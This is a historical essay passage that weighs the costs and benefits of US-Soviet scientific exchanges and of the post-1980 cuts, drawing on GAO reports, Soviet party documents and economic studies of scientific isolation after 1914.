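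Most of these people had little evidence to base a judgment on. By the end of 1973 the two governments had approved 44 projects under the science and technology agreement, but the participants had held only nine project meetings, at least five of them about the same two projects. Several coordinators could not make a forecast because they did not know the state of Soviet technology in their own field. Byrnes found that about 150 people took part in working-group meetings in 1973, but that three years after the agreement only one American scientist had begun research in the Soviet Union under it.

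Both governments caused delays. In May 1973 the Bureau of Reclamation, which builds and runs dams in the western United States, wrote to its Soviet counterpart to arrange an exchange of information. The Soviet side took twelve weeks to reply, and a translation then took almost six weeks to reach the bureau from the American embassy. The United States had still not appointed project chairmen in computing and microbiology a year after the working groups first met.

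Language was a persistent problem. A group working on marine pollution received technical papers from the Soviet side, but its chairman could not assess them because there was no money to translate them. The head of a project on chemical reactors could not find an American scientist who was qualified, fluent in Russian and willing to take part. GAO recommended choosing fewer projects, funding them properly and training people in Russian, but it did not recommend ending the agreements.

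The National Science Foundation told GAO that it was tightly controlling the pace of computing exchanges to avoid a one-way flow of computer technology to the Soviet Union. The slow progress was partly Washington's choice, so it is poor evidence of what Soviet computer scientists had to offer.

### Where joint research worked

Oceanography went much better. In 1976 the Congressional Research Service asked American participants to assess the ocean agreement, and several replied (Nierenberg, Wooster, Maxwell and colleagues, *Correspondence to Dr. Herman T. Franssen*, 1976). The agreement's main success was POLYMODE, a joint study of how water circulates in the deep North Atlantic, which merged a Soviet programme with an American one. The Soviet side had good theorists and plenty of research ships, while the Americans had better instruments. Arthur Maxwell of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution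 judged that the two contributions were similar in size and that each side was probably getting as much as it gave. He doubted that the United States could have mounted a large enough programme alone.

William Nierenberg, the director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, called the agreement the most successful of its kind he had ever been involved in. He thought it succeeded because leaders on both sides accepted only projects that ordinary scientists wanted to do and that they had the people, money and ships to carry out. The science and technology agreement started with the politics, which probably explains much of the difference in how well the two worked.

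Even the oceanographers had many complaints. Soviet colleagues answered letters late, missed meetings and did not reliably keep to their ship schedules, and Maxwell described the first few years as only "mildly productive". A participant from Duke University's marine laboratory was more critical of his own side, noting that the American working party on marine biology had not met to agree on a position before it arrived in Moscow in December 1974. Warren Wooster of the University of Washington pointed out that Soviet scientists had joined one major project, the Deep Sea Drilling Project, before the agreement took effect, but he credited the agreement with making Soviet participation in POLYMODE much easier.

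Outside oceanography, Byrnes thought that Americans had gained most in mathematics and basic physics, and that American medicine had learned from Soviet research on hypertension, immunology and blood diseases. This fits what American coordinators told GAO. Like Alexander, they found Soviet theory stronger than its application, and they blamed poor quality control and production standards. Coordinators in environmental work saw weaknesses in Soviet instruments and computing. Americans therefore had most to learn in subjects that depended more on ideas than on equipment.

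Medical exchanges could also benefit the United States even if Soviet medicine was no better than American medicine, because they offered different patients, different treatments or an independent check on results. A report to Congress on fiscal years 1981 and 1982, among the State Department papers in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements* file, describes a study of 1,648 patients with advanced heart disease, about a third of them Soviet. American doctors were treating some of their patients with bypass surgery, while Soviet doctors were giving a comparable group intensive drug treatment. In another project, laboratories in both countries exposed rats to low levels of microwave radiation for long periods. Both saw changes in blood chemistry and behaviour that American researchers had never before observed at such low exposures. Soviet scientists were also studying people exposed to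 microwaves at work, and the United States had almost no human data of its own.

Evaluators disagreed about cooperation in space. State Department officials wrote in about 1984 that the space agreement had been one of the few in which the balance of benefits clearly favoured the United States. Tsypkin wrote that the Apollo-Soyuz flight of 1975, in which an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit, cost the United States $250 million and convinced the American participants that they were well ahead of the Soviets. He added that the Soviet side "surely" picked up valuable information, but he did not name any. Both views may be right, since Apollo-Soyuz was a single expensive project and the agreement later covered others, such as a Soviet biological research satellite launched in December 1983 with American equipment on board.

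The science and technology agreement was due to expire on 24 May 1977. On 28 March, Frank Press asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess its benefits and advise on the form of a new one. The academy had eight weeks to evaluate five years of work in about a dozen fields. The request led to the National Research Council's *Review of the US/USSR Agreement on Cooperation* (1977). The two governments renewed the agreement, and it ran until July 1982.

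*Cooperation In Science And Technology* (Ailes and Pardee, 1986), the fullest study of that agreement, was published after the agreement had ended. It compared the activities, participants, funding and publications of the 11 working groups, which ranged from physics and chemical catalysis to corrosion and science policy. Carey, who reviewed the book, concluded from it that a few groups had started quickly and achieved respectable results, while several others had little to show. A few more had started late and were cut off when the agreement lapsed under the American sanction, before anyone could tell whether they were working.

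### What Americans learned about the Soviet Union

The main evaluation of the academy's own exchange came in December 1977 from a panel led by Carl Kaysen of Princeton University. According to the National Research Council, the panel drew on surveys of more than 100 American participants and found that the United States had gained substantial scientific benefits. It placed even more value on the less tangible benefits, such as keeping up with new developments in Soviet science and widening the international scientific community. It also concluded that the Americans had probably taught their Soviet colleagues more than they had learned from them, though it expected the exchange to become more equal.

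The academy was judging its own programme, and it surveyed people who had chosen to go and would tend to remember their trips as worthwhile. Given that bias, their admission that they had taught more than they learned is quite believable, because another answer would have served the academy better.

The panel valued the exchange even though the Soviet side learned more from it, because Americans had few other ways to find out what Soviet laboratories were doing. Soviet scientists could already read about American research in journals. American hosts made this argument when their government refused visas to Soviet visitors. They said the United States would clearly gain from the visits, since their own work was already published and the Soviet work was largely unknown. The National Research Council reports that the hosts had little success.

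The intelligence agencies benefited too. Deutch and colleagues wrote in their memorandum for the Corson panel that Americans on scientific exchanges had supplied "significant intelligence reporting of Soviet military technology". They gave no examples in the unclassified version, so readers of it can't tell how important the information was. But the memorandum was about the damage that exchanges might do, so they probably had little reason to exaggerate the benefits.

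They also found that information flowed much more evenly among senior scientists than among less experienced ones. By that measure, the academy's exchange of established researchers was a better deal than IREX's exchange of graduate students and young faculty.

American intelligence had reached a similar verdict twenty years earlier. McGrath's 1960s CIA article, *The Scientific and Cultural Exchange*, cites an annual interagency review which found that the Soviet Union might have made a slight net gain from scientific exchanges. The reviewers thought the United States had come out ahead only in atomic energy, where American officials had negotiated the visits carefully. McGrath accepted the slight loss because the wider programme had opened Soviet territory to Americans in a way unimaginable under Stalin.

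Americans learned about Soviet society as well as Soviet science. Byrnes found that the scholars who went generally came home more critical of the Soviet system. This was partly because of how the Soviet authorities treated them, which he called a "colossal Soviet political blunder" because the resentment affected American scholarship on every aspect of Soviet life. The finding would disappoint anyone who hoped that exchanges would produce mutual goodwill, but it suggests that the participants learned something they could not have learned from books.

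### Training specialists on the Soviet Union

By 1955 only a dozen or so American scholars had lived and studied in the Soviet Union. By 1975 more than a thousand had spent at least two months there, about 80 per cent of them working in some branch of Russian studies. Byrnes calculated that the American government, foundations and universities spent less than $50 million over those years on academic exchanges with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, a fifth of what Tsypkin says the United States spent on Apollo-Soyuz.

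Officials who worried about leaks also valued this training. Admiral Inman, who had pressed for tighter controls, said in 1983 that exchanges were important in supplying the intelligence agencies and the Foreign Service with specialists who knew Soviet society firsthand. Tsypkin, who reports the remark, agreed, and thought producing such specialists was the one American aim in exchanges that served the national interest.

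By then the United States was short of such specialists. In a July 1983 memorandum (now in the Reagan Library's *Science/Space, etc* file), Jack Matlock, a Soviet expert on the National Security Council staff, supported a bill to create a $50 million fund for Soviet and East European studies. He warned of a "crisis" in the country's capacity for training and research, which he traced to the 1970s. He wrote that young Americans had turned inward after Vietnam, and that enrolments in Russian had fallen to less than half their 1960s peak. A major federal education programme had ended just as private foundations were withdrawing their money, so universities had cut their Soviet programmes. Matlock did not mention the exchange cuts of 1980 among the causes.

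The dates support him, because nearly all of the problems in American Soviet studies predated the invasion of Afghanistan. In testimony prepared for Congress that same week, Mark Palmer of the State Department cited a study that found 1,074 specialists working in the field when the country needed about 1,660. The shortage was worst in sociology, which had 18 to 20 specialists and needed 88. American universities produced an average of only eight doctoral dissertations a year on Soviet foreign policy between 1974 and 1979, and college enrolments in Russian fell by a third between 1972 and 1980.

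The cuts may still have made things worse. Tsypkin says IREX scaled down its Soviet programme in 1980. The bill Matlock supported would have given part of its income to IREX so that more Americans could work in Soviet archives and institutes. Its sponsors evidently thought specialists needed time in the Soviet Union. But sending students to Moscow would have done little for universities that were closing those students' departments.

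### End the exchanges or bargain harder?

Critics had good reasons to say the exchanges were unequal, and some of their best evidence came from people who ran the exchanges. Philip Handler told Congress in 1978 that American scientists who invited particular Soviet colleagues heard "with monotonous regularity" that those colleagues could not come and that the Americans should accept somebody else. Tsypkin added that Moscow was reluctant to let Americans into its strongest fields, such as mathematics, or its best research centres. He gave the example of Chernogolovka, a group of academy institutes near Moscow where he presumed classified research took place.

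He also objected that the Soviet Union sent engineers while the United States sent historians. One contributor to IREX's *A Balance Sheet for East-West Exchanges* (1980) replied that each side sent the people it wanted to send, so the arrangement was neither unbalanced nor unfair. This is a reasonable answer on fairness, since historians and engineers wanted to learn different things. It does not meet the security objection, because an exchange that suits both sides can still strengthen an opponent's armed forces.

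Tsypkin's argument about secrecy is more serious. A 1983 Soviet law made it a crime to pass professional information to foreigners without permission, punishable by up to eight years of hard labour. He concluded that any prudent Soviet scientist would listen as much and say as little as possible. The law must have made some conversations less useful, but it came too late to explain what happened in the 1970s. Soviet scientists were already under orders then to discuss only published results, yet Americans still brought home the intelligence that Deutch and colleagues described.

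In one case he made an official source sound harsher than it was. He quoted GAO as reporting that the exchange of know-how might favour the Soviet Union. In the full passage, GAO was describing what better cooperation would require. It said the United States might have to commit more people and money to reach its goals, even though the exchange of know-how might favour the Soviet Union.

He had stronger evidence in a review that several government agencies carried out late in the Carter presidency. It found that Washington had approved many projects because they helped détente, whatever their scientific value. Nobody was in overall charge, and nobody could establish how much the United States was spending. GAO had already found in 1975 that the agencies kept no overall account of what the science and technology projects cost.

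All of these complaints can support a demand for better terms, which is what Tsypkin (1986) wanted. He called for a risk assessment of each new programme, oversight by a committee reporting to Congress, and strict reciprocity, so that Soviet visitors would get only as much access as Americans did. His best evidence that this could work came from IREX. Tsypkin reports that once the State Department became more selective about admitting Soviet participants, IREX got the Soviet side to accept more Americans who studied contemporary Soviet affairs, a subject Moscow had resisted for years. A government can use this tactic only while it has Soviet applicants to turn down, so it has much less to withhold once it has stopped an exchange.

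American officials had bargained in this way since the early years. In 1962 Soviet negotiators refused to include automation specialists in the new exchange agreement, but Soviet scientists and officials then made separate requests to visit American computer centres. According to McGrath, the State Department treated these requests as a single campaign. It held up two visits while it examined what Americans would get in return, turned down two others and cut a fifth visitor's itinerary to a few centres doing unclassified work.

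This approach failed in the case of the Grand Coulee Dam, the largest in the United States. Soviet officials had three times refused to let Americans visit a comparable dam in the Soviet Union, so the US government rejected their request to see Grand Coulee. The Soviet officials then approached an American company whose equipment was installed there, and the company arranged a two-day tour. An American coordinator told GAO that the United States had thereby lost its means of getting into the Soviet dam. Americans had no similar way around a Soviet refusal, because they could arrange visits in the Soviet Union only through official channels.

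Strict reciprocity also has drawbacks if officials apply it visit by visit. The 1972 science agreement called for overall balance but explicitly did not require it in each project. In 1978 a Soviet team spent six weeks in the United States collecting more than 1,000 varieties of wild sunflower. In August 1982 two Americans made the return trip and came back with over 500 varieties of forage plants to test in the dry pastures of the Southwest. Each trip helped only the visiting side, and the Americans had to wait four years for theirs, so the exchange looks fair only when both trips are counted.

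### What the United States lost after 1980

According to partial State Department records in the Reagan Library, activity under the seven remaining agreements had fallen by about 1984 to less than 20 per cent of the 1979 level. The department also compared American participation in 1982 with 1979 under each agreement, and its papers include examples of what Americans were getting from several of them.

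| Agreement | American participation in 1982, as a share of 1979 | Example of an American gain |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0% | None given |
| World oceans | 5% | Joint Antarctic cruise on a Soviet ship, 1982 |
| Science and technology | 11% | Research on polymer concrete |
| Agriculture | 21% | Forage plants and early information on the grain harvest |
| Environment | 45% | Joint cruise to study pollution in the Pacific, 1983 |
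| Transportation | 50% | None given |
| Health and artificial heart | 54% | Heart disease and microwave studies |
| Atomic energy | 75% | Joint experiments in high-energy physics |

The Carter and Reagan administrations protected health and atomic physics much better than oceanography, where American scientists had reported some of the most equal cooperation. The Antarctic cruise took 13 American scientists and saved the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration about $1.25 million. The following year the ocean agreement produced only a few routine visits. (The percentages are rough. Thirteen people could be 5 per cent of the 1979 total only if at least 260 Americans took part that year, so the department may not have counted the cruise.)

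Agriculture is the clearest example of a sanction that deprived the United States of information. Washington stopped all activity under the agreement in January 1980, and none took place in the 1981 fiscal year. In August 1982 three American officials toured Soviet grain regions for about $14,000 to improve the U.S. government's early estimates of the harvest, which affected world supplies and American exports. But a ban on high-level meetings remained. The Soviet side had made one such meeting an unofficial condition for letting the American agricultural attaché travel to report on the crops, so the United States was also giving up his reports.

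The polymer concrete project was unusual because the Soviet Union was thought to be weak at applying its science. According to the State Department, the American participant used information from the project to win a contract for building MX missile bases. About two years after the science and technology agreement lapsed, officials were looking for a way to revive the project under the housing agreement. The department described the contract in a single sentence and did not say how much the Soviet information had contributed. Still, the case is a documented link between an exchange and a weapons programme, and it benefited the American military. Investigators had great trouble finding such links on the Soviet side.

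Officials who wanted to expand cooperation wrote these papers, so they chose their best examples. They did not estimate the value of projects that never started. GAO and the Kaysen panel reported before the cuts, so neither could measure their effects. The surviving figures therefore show a few definite American losses, mostly small in money terms, but no total.

The damage was still growing in 1984. Both administrations had kept most of the agreements in force so that cooperation could recover later, but the State Department doubted that this was enough. It wrote that the United States had kept the structure of five of the agreements "while watching them atrophy". The ban on high-level contacts had prevented the appointment of an American co-chairman for the environmental agreement, and the Environmental Protection Agency was struggling to organise even routine business. Several health projects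 would finish within three years, and the department expected that they would not be replaced unless the administration gave clear direction.

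## What isolation cost each side, from Soviet documents and statistical studies

By 1984 State Department officials could list some of what Americans had lost through the cuts. Soviet losses are much less well documented. Party documents show that in the first months of 1980 Soviet leaders focused on the war, the Moscow Olympics and Western Europe, and paid little visible attention to science. The documents contain no evidence that losing exchanges affected Soviet policy in Afghanistan or Poland. Economists have since measured how research changes when scientists lose or regain contact. The most relevant study found that a far harsher break than the one in 1980 did serious damage, some of it to the scientists who had imposed it.

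### How Moscow saw the cuts

On 5 February 1980, four weeks after Washington began postponing meetings, the Secretariat of the Soviet Communist Party, which ran the party's day-to-day business, took a decision on "the decrease in cultural exchanges with the USA". The Bukovsky Archive's *1980*, a catalogue of party papers, lists the ten-page decision by title but does not include its text. The title could refer to American cuts or to Soviet ones, and it is not certain that the Secretariat discussed science.

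The other titles give a rough idea of what concerned the leaders. Of the 29 documents in the catalogue from 2 January to 25 March 1980, nine are about Afghanistan and five are about the Moscow Olympics, which President Carter wanted other countries to boycott. Only the decision of 5 February is specifically about exchanges with the United States. The Olympic papers total 42 pages, and the Secretariat approved some of them the same day.

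Vladimir Bukovsky, a dissident whom the Soviet Union had expelled in 1976, copied these papers in Moscow in 1992 for a court case about the party, so they are not a fair sample of party business. He had little reason to look for files about oceanography. The records of the Soviet academy and GKNT would be a better place to look for the harm isolation did.

One published decision on relations with the American academy dates from 16 December 1980, when the Secretariat approved preliminary talks in Moscow with an American delegation on arms control. In its letter asking for permission, reproduced in the Bukovsky Archive, the Soviet academy reported that the American academy's foreign secretary, T. Malone, saw such talks as one way to restore the scientific meetings that had stopped early that year. The Soviet academy blamed "the American side" for breaking them off.

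In this account the Americans had ended the meetings and now wanted them back. The Soviet academy needed the party's approval, so it had good reason to present the talks as an American request. Still, the archive records that five party secretaries, including the party's chief ideologist, Mikhail Suslov, voted in favour and required the academy to submit the delegation's membership and instructions for confirmation. Moscow evidently wanted this contact enough to approve it at a high level, though its subject was security rather than research. A week earlier the Secretariat had taken a 30-page decision on financing international scientific cooperation, according to the Bukovsky Archive's *Cultural Events, Science, Economy*, so it was still considering scientific contact abroad after almost a year of cuts.

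The Politburo's main response to the crisis was diplomatic. The Bukovsky Archive's *Soviet Interests post Invasion* (2016) reproduces parts of a top-secret decision of 28 January 1980. Four senior figures, including the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and the KGB chairman, Yuri Andropov, drafted the recommendations. They wanted a "balanced and firm line" against what they considered provocations by the Carter administration. The published measures concern NATO, China, the Non-Aligned Movement, the Islamic countries and Iran, but not scientific exchanges.

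A week earlier, on 20 January, Oleg Bogomolov, who directed a Soviet institute on the economies of the socialist countries, had sent the party's Central Committee and the KGB a much gloomier assessment. Bogomolov (1980), in *Some Ideas About Foreign Policy Results of the 1970s*, listed 11 kinds of damage from the invasion and thought they far outweighed its benefits. They included a dangerous new front in the south, lost influence in the Muslim world and the burden of aid to Afghanistan. The fifth was a sharp rise in economic and technological pressure on the Soviet Union.

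Bogomolov did not mention scientific exchanges. He was probably thinking mainly of the restrictions on grain and high-technology exports that Carter had announced on 4 January, and he wrote before the American academy voted for its moratorium. His note shows that a well-placed Soviet adviser thought Western technological pressure did the country real harm, but not how much of that harm came from cancelled visits.

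American officials also treated Soviet dependence on the West as an economic question. In November 1981 Richard Allen, the national security adviser, sent President Reagan the CIA's *Dependence of Soviet Military Power on Economic Relations With the West* (1981), recommending it as an important assessment of whether the Soviet economy could support the country's military build-up. Other American assessments remain closed. The Office of the Historian's *Intelligence Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* (1980) appears in the State Department's volume on the Soviet Union with all 24 lines withheld, so its subject is unknown.

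### Other routes to Western science

A Soviet scientist who lost an American partner could still look for a partner in Western Europe or Japan, attend international conferences, or read American publications. These alternatives could replace some kinds of contact much better than others.

The Soviet Union was building scientific ties with Western Europe well before its 1972 agreements with the United States. The Russian historian Yungblud (2022), in *The Way to the Rubicon*, dates a Soviet agreement with Finland on science and technology to 1955. By 1967 the Soviet Union also had scientific ties with Norway, the Benelux countries, Italy, France and Britain. Yungblud describes the US government as jealous of these ties, partly because American firms were missing out on business.

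Soviet leaders valued these ties partly because they could weaken American influence in Europe. When French President de Gaulle visited the Soviet Union in 1966, Moscow instructed its ambassadors to seek solutions to European problems with almost no American interference. By 1968 this policy had produced a declaration on scientific and technical cooperation across Europe, with proposals for joint research centres, exchanges of patents and licences, and mixed commissions. By 1980, then, the Soviet Union had been preparing for more than a decade to do science with Western Europe without the Americans.

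After the invasion, the Politburo tried to exploit the same division. In January it called for more influence over France and West Germany and "the greatest use" of their differences with Washington over how to respond. On 1 February it decided to explain Soviet views on disarmament and Afghanistan to Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor, and the Finnish politician Kalevi Sorsa. The leaders' aim was political, but any success in keeping Western Europe out of American sanctions would also have protected scientific contacts there.

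Deutch and colleagues wrote in 1982 that the Soviets "presumably" made full use of the advanced technology available to them through exchanges with Western Europe and Japan. They gave no figures, so it is unclear whether these exchanges grew to replace the lost American ones or just continued as before.

Not every ally carried on as before. Peter Blaker, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament on 21 April 1980 that neither the British Council nor the Arts Council had sponsored a Soviet cultural visit in the previous four months. The discussion, recorded in Hansard (1980), was about orchestras and other cultural visits, and British laboratories may have behaved differently.

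Reading foreign literature was the largest substitute for visits. According to Deutch and colleagues, perhaps 100,000 people in the Soviet Union sifted and distributed unclassified technical material from the West and Japan. The three American programmes had brought roughly 1,100 Soviet visitors a year in the late 1970s. If both figures are about right, there were about 90 people handling foreign literature for each annual visitor.

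But Deutch and colleagues doubted that this huge effort sped up technology transfer effectively. If reading worked badly, a personal visit was harder to replace, as Tsypkin believed. However, what a returning visitor had learned still had to pass through the same Soviet system and could get lost there too.

The cuts also left individual visits and most conferences open, so a Soviet physicist could still learn what American physicists had published and could often meet them. Long stays in leading American laboratories and joint experiments that needed equipment from both countries were much harder to replace. Losing these probably hurt the Soviet Union, but less broadly than talk of isolation suggests.

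### Did the pressure change Soviet policy?

By April 1980 the Politburo had seen most of Carter's response to the invasion. On 10 April it approved a report by Gromyko, Andropov and two colleagues (*CPSU CC Politburo Decision on Afghanistan*, 1980, Wilson Center Digital Archive). The four called sending in troops "a timely and a correct action". They would consider withdrawal only if the situation in and around Afghanistan had improved and the Afghan leadership asked for it.

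The report does mention Western pressure. Its drafters wanted to reduce the tension they believed the West had created. But they had noticed that most West European governments no longer demanded withdrawal before any settlement, and took this as a sign that resistance was softening. They also planned to bring the American military presence in the Indian Ocean and the Persian Gulf into any negotiations. Their conditions for leaving did not include a return to normal trade or scientific contact.

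Gromyko and Andropov had been among the main advocates of the invasion, so they were unlikely to call it a mistake four months later. Later events are a better test of whether sanctions had worn down the leadership. Soviet troops stayed for almost nine more years. As late as 24 January 1989, the Politburo was approving measures for the "impending withdrawal" (CPSU Central Committee, *CPSU CC Politburo Decision of 24 January 1989*, 1989), and the last units left the following month.

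Broad scientific cooperation had resumed in 1985, more than three years before Soviet troops left Afghanistan, so it is hard to believe that Soviet leaders withdrew to regain exchanges they already had. Supporters of the cuts could still argue that the cuts added to a general pressure that took years to work, and the dates cannot disprove this. The dates also don't show that restoring exchanges brought about the withdrawal.

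Much greater pressures pushed the same way. The war killed more than 13,000 Soviet soldiers, and the economy was in trouble. Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, describes a dispute about when Soviet leaders began to worry seriously about economic decline. The political scientist William Wohlforth thought new ideas about policy reached the leadership in 1982 or 1983. Mark Kramer, a historian of the Cold War, replied that Politburo transcripts from 1980 were already full of apprehension.

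The party's files partly support Kramer. According to the Bukovsky Archive catalogue, in February 1981 the Secretariat was dealing with letters from the public about bread shortages and complaints that people could not buy cooking salt. Exchange cuts may have made Soviet technical problems slightly worse, but they would have been a very small concern for leaders struggling to supply bread.

In Poland too, the sums at stake were far larger than those spent on scientific exchanges. A party document of September 1982, nine months after Reagan's announcement, lists Soviet support for the Polish government: $690 million in credits, a $450 million grant and deferred payments worth $1,790 million. The total, more than $2.9 billion, was over 50 times Byrnes's figure for American spending on academic exchanges with the whole region up to 1975. The two sums measure different things, but a government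 paying billions to keep Poland under communist rule would hardly have changed course to save a programme of that size.

The timing makes it slightly more plausible that the American cuts had influence in Poland than in Afghanistan, because the Polish government lifted martial law in July 1983, while many of the cuts were still in force. But Washington had imposed separate sanctions on Poland itself, which gave Polish leaders a much more direct reason to act than the loss of US-Soviet agreements on energy and space.

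The cuts may have been meant as retribution as well as leverage. Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, who surveyed 103 cases of economic sanctions, counted a success when the target changed its policies, capabilities or government. Nossal (1989), in *International Sanctions as International Punishment*, argued that this overlooks retribution, a purpose most people recognise in ordinary life. Punishment can aim to compel a wrongdoer to stop or to prevent a repetition, but it can also be imposed for what the wrongdoer has already done. He used the American sanctions over Afghanistan to illustrate retributive motives.

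This would explain why politicians keep using sanctions they doubt will work. In July 1982, the month he became secretary of state, George Shultz said that American trade sanctions meant to change other countries' behaviour had "basically" not worked. American officials had long seen other uses for them. In 1963, according to Yungblud, Walt Rostow, a senior State Department official, called trade restrictions a symbol of resolve and of moral condemnation of the Soviet Union.

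Nossal describes punishment as public condemnation combined with the loss of something the offender values. The exchange cuts clearly expressed condemnation, and they also took away something Moscow valued, if the CIA was right that it wanted scientific agreements to obtain technology. So the cuts can count as punishment even though they failed as leverage. But the punishment was badly aimed, because Soviet scientists lost trips over the Politburo's decision to send the troops.

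### What the break after 1914 did to research

The best measurements of scientific isolation come from a much more severe case, the First World War and its aftermath. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied how the war split scientists in the Allied countries, including Britain, France and the United States, from those in Germany, Austria-Hungary and the other Central Powers. The split outlasted the fighting because Allied scientists organised a boycott to punish German and Austrian colleagues for supporting the war effort. They announced that personal relations in science would have to wait until the Central Powers could rejoin "the concert of civilized nations". The boycott officially ended in June 1926.

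In 1919 organisers excluded German scientists from every international conference, and in 1924 and 1925 they still excluded them from about half. Germany sent 70 mathematicians to the international congress in 1912 but none in 1920 or 1924. Journals also took longer to arrive. Before the First World War, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100.

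Iaria and colleagues compiled a census of the world's university scientists and collected papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. They identified which countries the authors came from and whose research they cited. After 1914 the share of citations to recent research from the opposing camp fell by 22 percentage points relative to research from home, a decline of about 85 per cent.

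Scientists continued to cite the opposing camp's prewar papers much as before, which suggests that they did not know about the newer work, not that they had read it and refused to cite it. Excluding chemistry, where work on poison gas had caused particular resentment, made little difference to the results.

The economists next asked whether this ignorance made scientists less productive. They compared fields that had relied on the opposing camp's best research with fields that had relied on the best research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended heavily on Germany, and 32 per cent of their pre-war citations to leading research went to the opposing camp. American biologists had relied more on work at home. The estimates imply that after 1914 biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to biologists'.

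Output fell at least twice as much among scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1 per cent of papers as among those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 per cent. More productive scientists lost far more output in absolute terms than less productive ones. Scientists cut off from leading foreign work also produced less research worthy of a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. These results held after the economists allowed for differences between countries and fields, and they found no sign that the affected scientists had died in the war at unusually high rates.

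The study measures losses in both camps and shows that a boycott can hurt the side that imposes it. The Allies imposed this one, and American biochemists lost access to the country that led their field. Citations to the opposing camp fell somewhat more among Allied scientists than among those of the Central Powers.

In 1980 the positions were nearly reversed. The United States led in most fields, so most American scientists depended much less on Soviet research than American biochemists had once depended on German research. By the same reasoning, American losses would have been greatest where Soviet work was especially strong, as in mathematics and theoretical physics. Soviet scientists in fields that relied on American research would have had more to lose, but only if the cuts actually kept that research from them.

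After 1914, scientists lost journals, conferences and personal contact together, whereas in 1980 the journals kept coming and most conferences stayed open. The earlier break also began with a world war and lasted 12 years, compared with five for the moratorium. Applying the 30 per cent figure to either side in the 1980s would therefore be a mistake.

The boycott years are a closer comparison to the Soviet case than the war years, because scientists chose to stay apart in peacetime. Iaria and colleagues used software that recognises related words to measure how similar the titles of papers were. Relative to papers from home, similarity to papers from the opposing camp fell by 0.46 standard deviations during the war and by 0.53 during the boycott. The war started the drift between the two camps' research but does not alone explain it.

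Research ties also recovered more slowly than conference attendance. Germany sent 106 mathematicians to the 1928 congress, the largest delegation after the host country's. But in the years after the boycott, the similarity of research between the camps was still 0.43 standard deviations below its earlier level, and it did not fully recover until 1930. If anything similar happened after 1985, new agreements would have brought scientists back together before their research had caught up, though the gap was presumably smaller because the 1980 break was partial.

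Scientists in neutral countries, by contrast, did not cite foreign research any less during the war or the boycott, and their research did not drift away from that of other countries. This shows that a boycott's effect depends heavily on whether third countries join it. In the early 1980s Soviet scientists had long-standing partners in Western Europe, some of whom probably remained available.

### Restored contact and stolen knowledge

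The end of communism offers the opposite test, because contact increased. *Book Translations as Idea Flows*, by Ran Abramitzky and Isabelle Sin (2014), used translations to trace how ideas moved between countries before and after the communist governments fell. According to Iaria and colleagues' summary, translations from Western languages into languages such as Russian were rare during the Cold War and rose substantially afterwards.

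This measures what readers in the communist countries gained, and so what they had been missing. But their own governments, not the American cuts, caused most of that isolation by deciding what publishers could translate and sell. Translated books are also very different from laboratory visits, and many Soviet scientists could read English or use the state's technical digests. Still, the study shows that the American cuts were a small addition to the barriers Soviet leaders had already built around their country.

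In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) found that when Soviet mathematicians arrived in large numbers, the Americans who faced the new competition became less productive relative to other American mathematicians. Decades of separation had left Soviet mathematicians strong in some specialities and less active in others, so Borjas and Doran could compare Americans who worked in the Soviet specialities with those who did not.

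That seems to contradict the findings that scientists suffered from losing contact in the First World War. Iaria and colleagues reconcile the two by pointing to the limited number of university posts and journal pages. An outstanding immigrant can bring new ideas and still take a job or journal space that would have gone to somebody else. Borjas and Doran measured a loss to established American mathematicians, but the newcomers' own work made up for much of it in the country's total output.

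Exchange visitors after 1980 would not have had the same effect, because they went home after weeks or months and did not compete for permanent posts. The study is a reason not to assume that more contact raises every host's output, but we can learn little from it about what Americans lost when a workshop with Soviet scientists did not take place.

Cutting exchanges left espionage untouched as a way of getting technology. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson used East German intelligence records to match the information that informants supplied from 1970 to 1989 to particular industries. They then examined the productivity gap between East and West Germany in each industry. The gap narrowed, relative to other industries, where East Germany had received more intelligence.

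Here East Germany gained, and the West lost part of its lead. This is compatible with the Allen panel's judgment that copying was often a poor way for the Soviet Union to catch up, because stolen knowledge can keep a gap from growing even when it is not enough to close it. East German factories were also probably better placed than most Soviet ones to use West German technology, since East and West Germany shared a language and an industrial past.

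The espionage study shows that Western knowledge could raise productivity in the Soviet bloc, which gives some support to Americans who feared that technology was strengthening it. The study gives much less support to cutting exchanges as a remedy, because the knowledge came from informants, and cancelling a workshop or letting a scientific agreement lapse did not stop them from reporting.

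## Whether cutting contact or keeping it protected Soviet dissidents

Many of the American scientists who wanted to cut contact were concerned about imprisoned colleagues, not technology. The academy began its moratorium to protest Sakharov's exile, so it can fairly be judged by what happened to him and other persecuted scientists. Threats to stay away got Soviet officials' attention, and American visitors helped isolated scientists, but there is little evidence that either freed a prisoner. The best-known prisoners went free in 1986, after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and the academy gave up its moratorium.

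Two other cases had already angered American scientists. In the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed in 1975, the West accepted Europe's post-war borders and the Soviet bloc promised to respect human rights. The physicist Yuri Orlov then set up a group in Moscow to monitor whether the Soviet Union was keeping its promise. In 1978 a court sentenced him to 12 years, the first seven in a labour camp. Anatoly Shcharansky, a computer scientist, got 13 years for treason and espionage. He was a refusenik, someone the Soviet government would not allow to emigrate.

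### The case for a boycott

Valentin Turchin led Amnesty International's group in Moscow before he emigrated and became a professor of computer science in New York. In January 1980 the magazine Physics Today printed his letter calling for a boycott, with a reply from Philip Handler. Both are in the record of the U.S. congressional hearing held that month.

Turchin objected to the Scientific Forum, a two-week meeting in Hamburg that February for scientists from the 35 Helsinki states. He accepted that protesting at an ordinary conference did some good, even if it produced only a mild resolution. But he thought the Forum's whole purpose was to approve the Helsinki process, which had led Orlov to prison. He believed Western delegates would endorse Moscow's treatment of the agreement by attending, whatever they said there.

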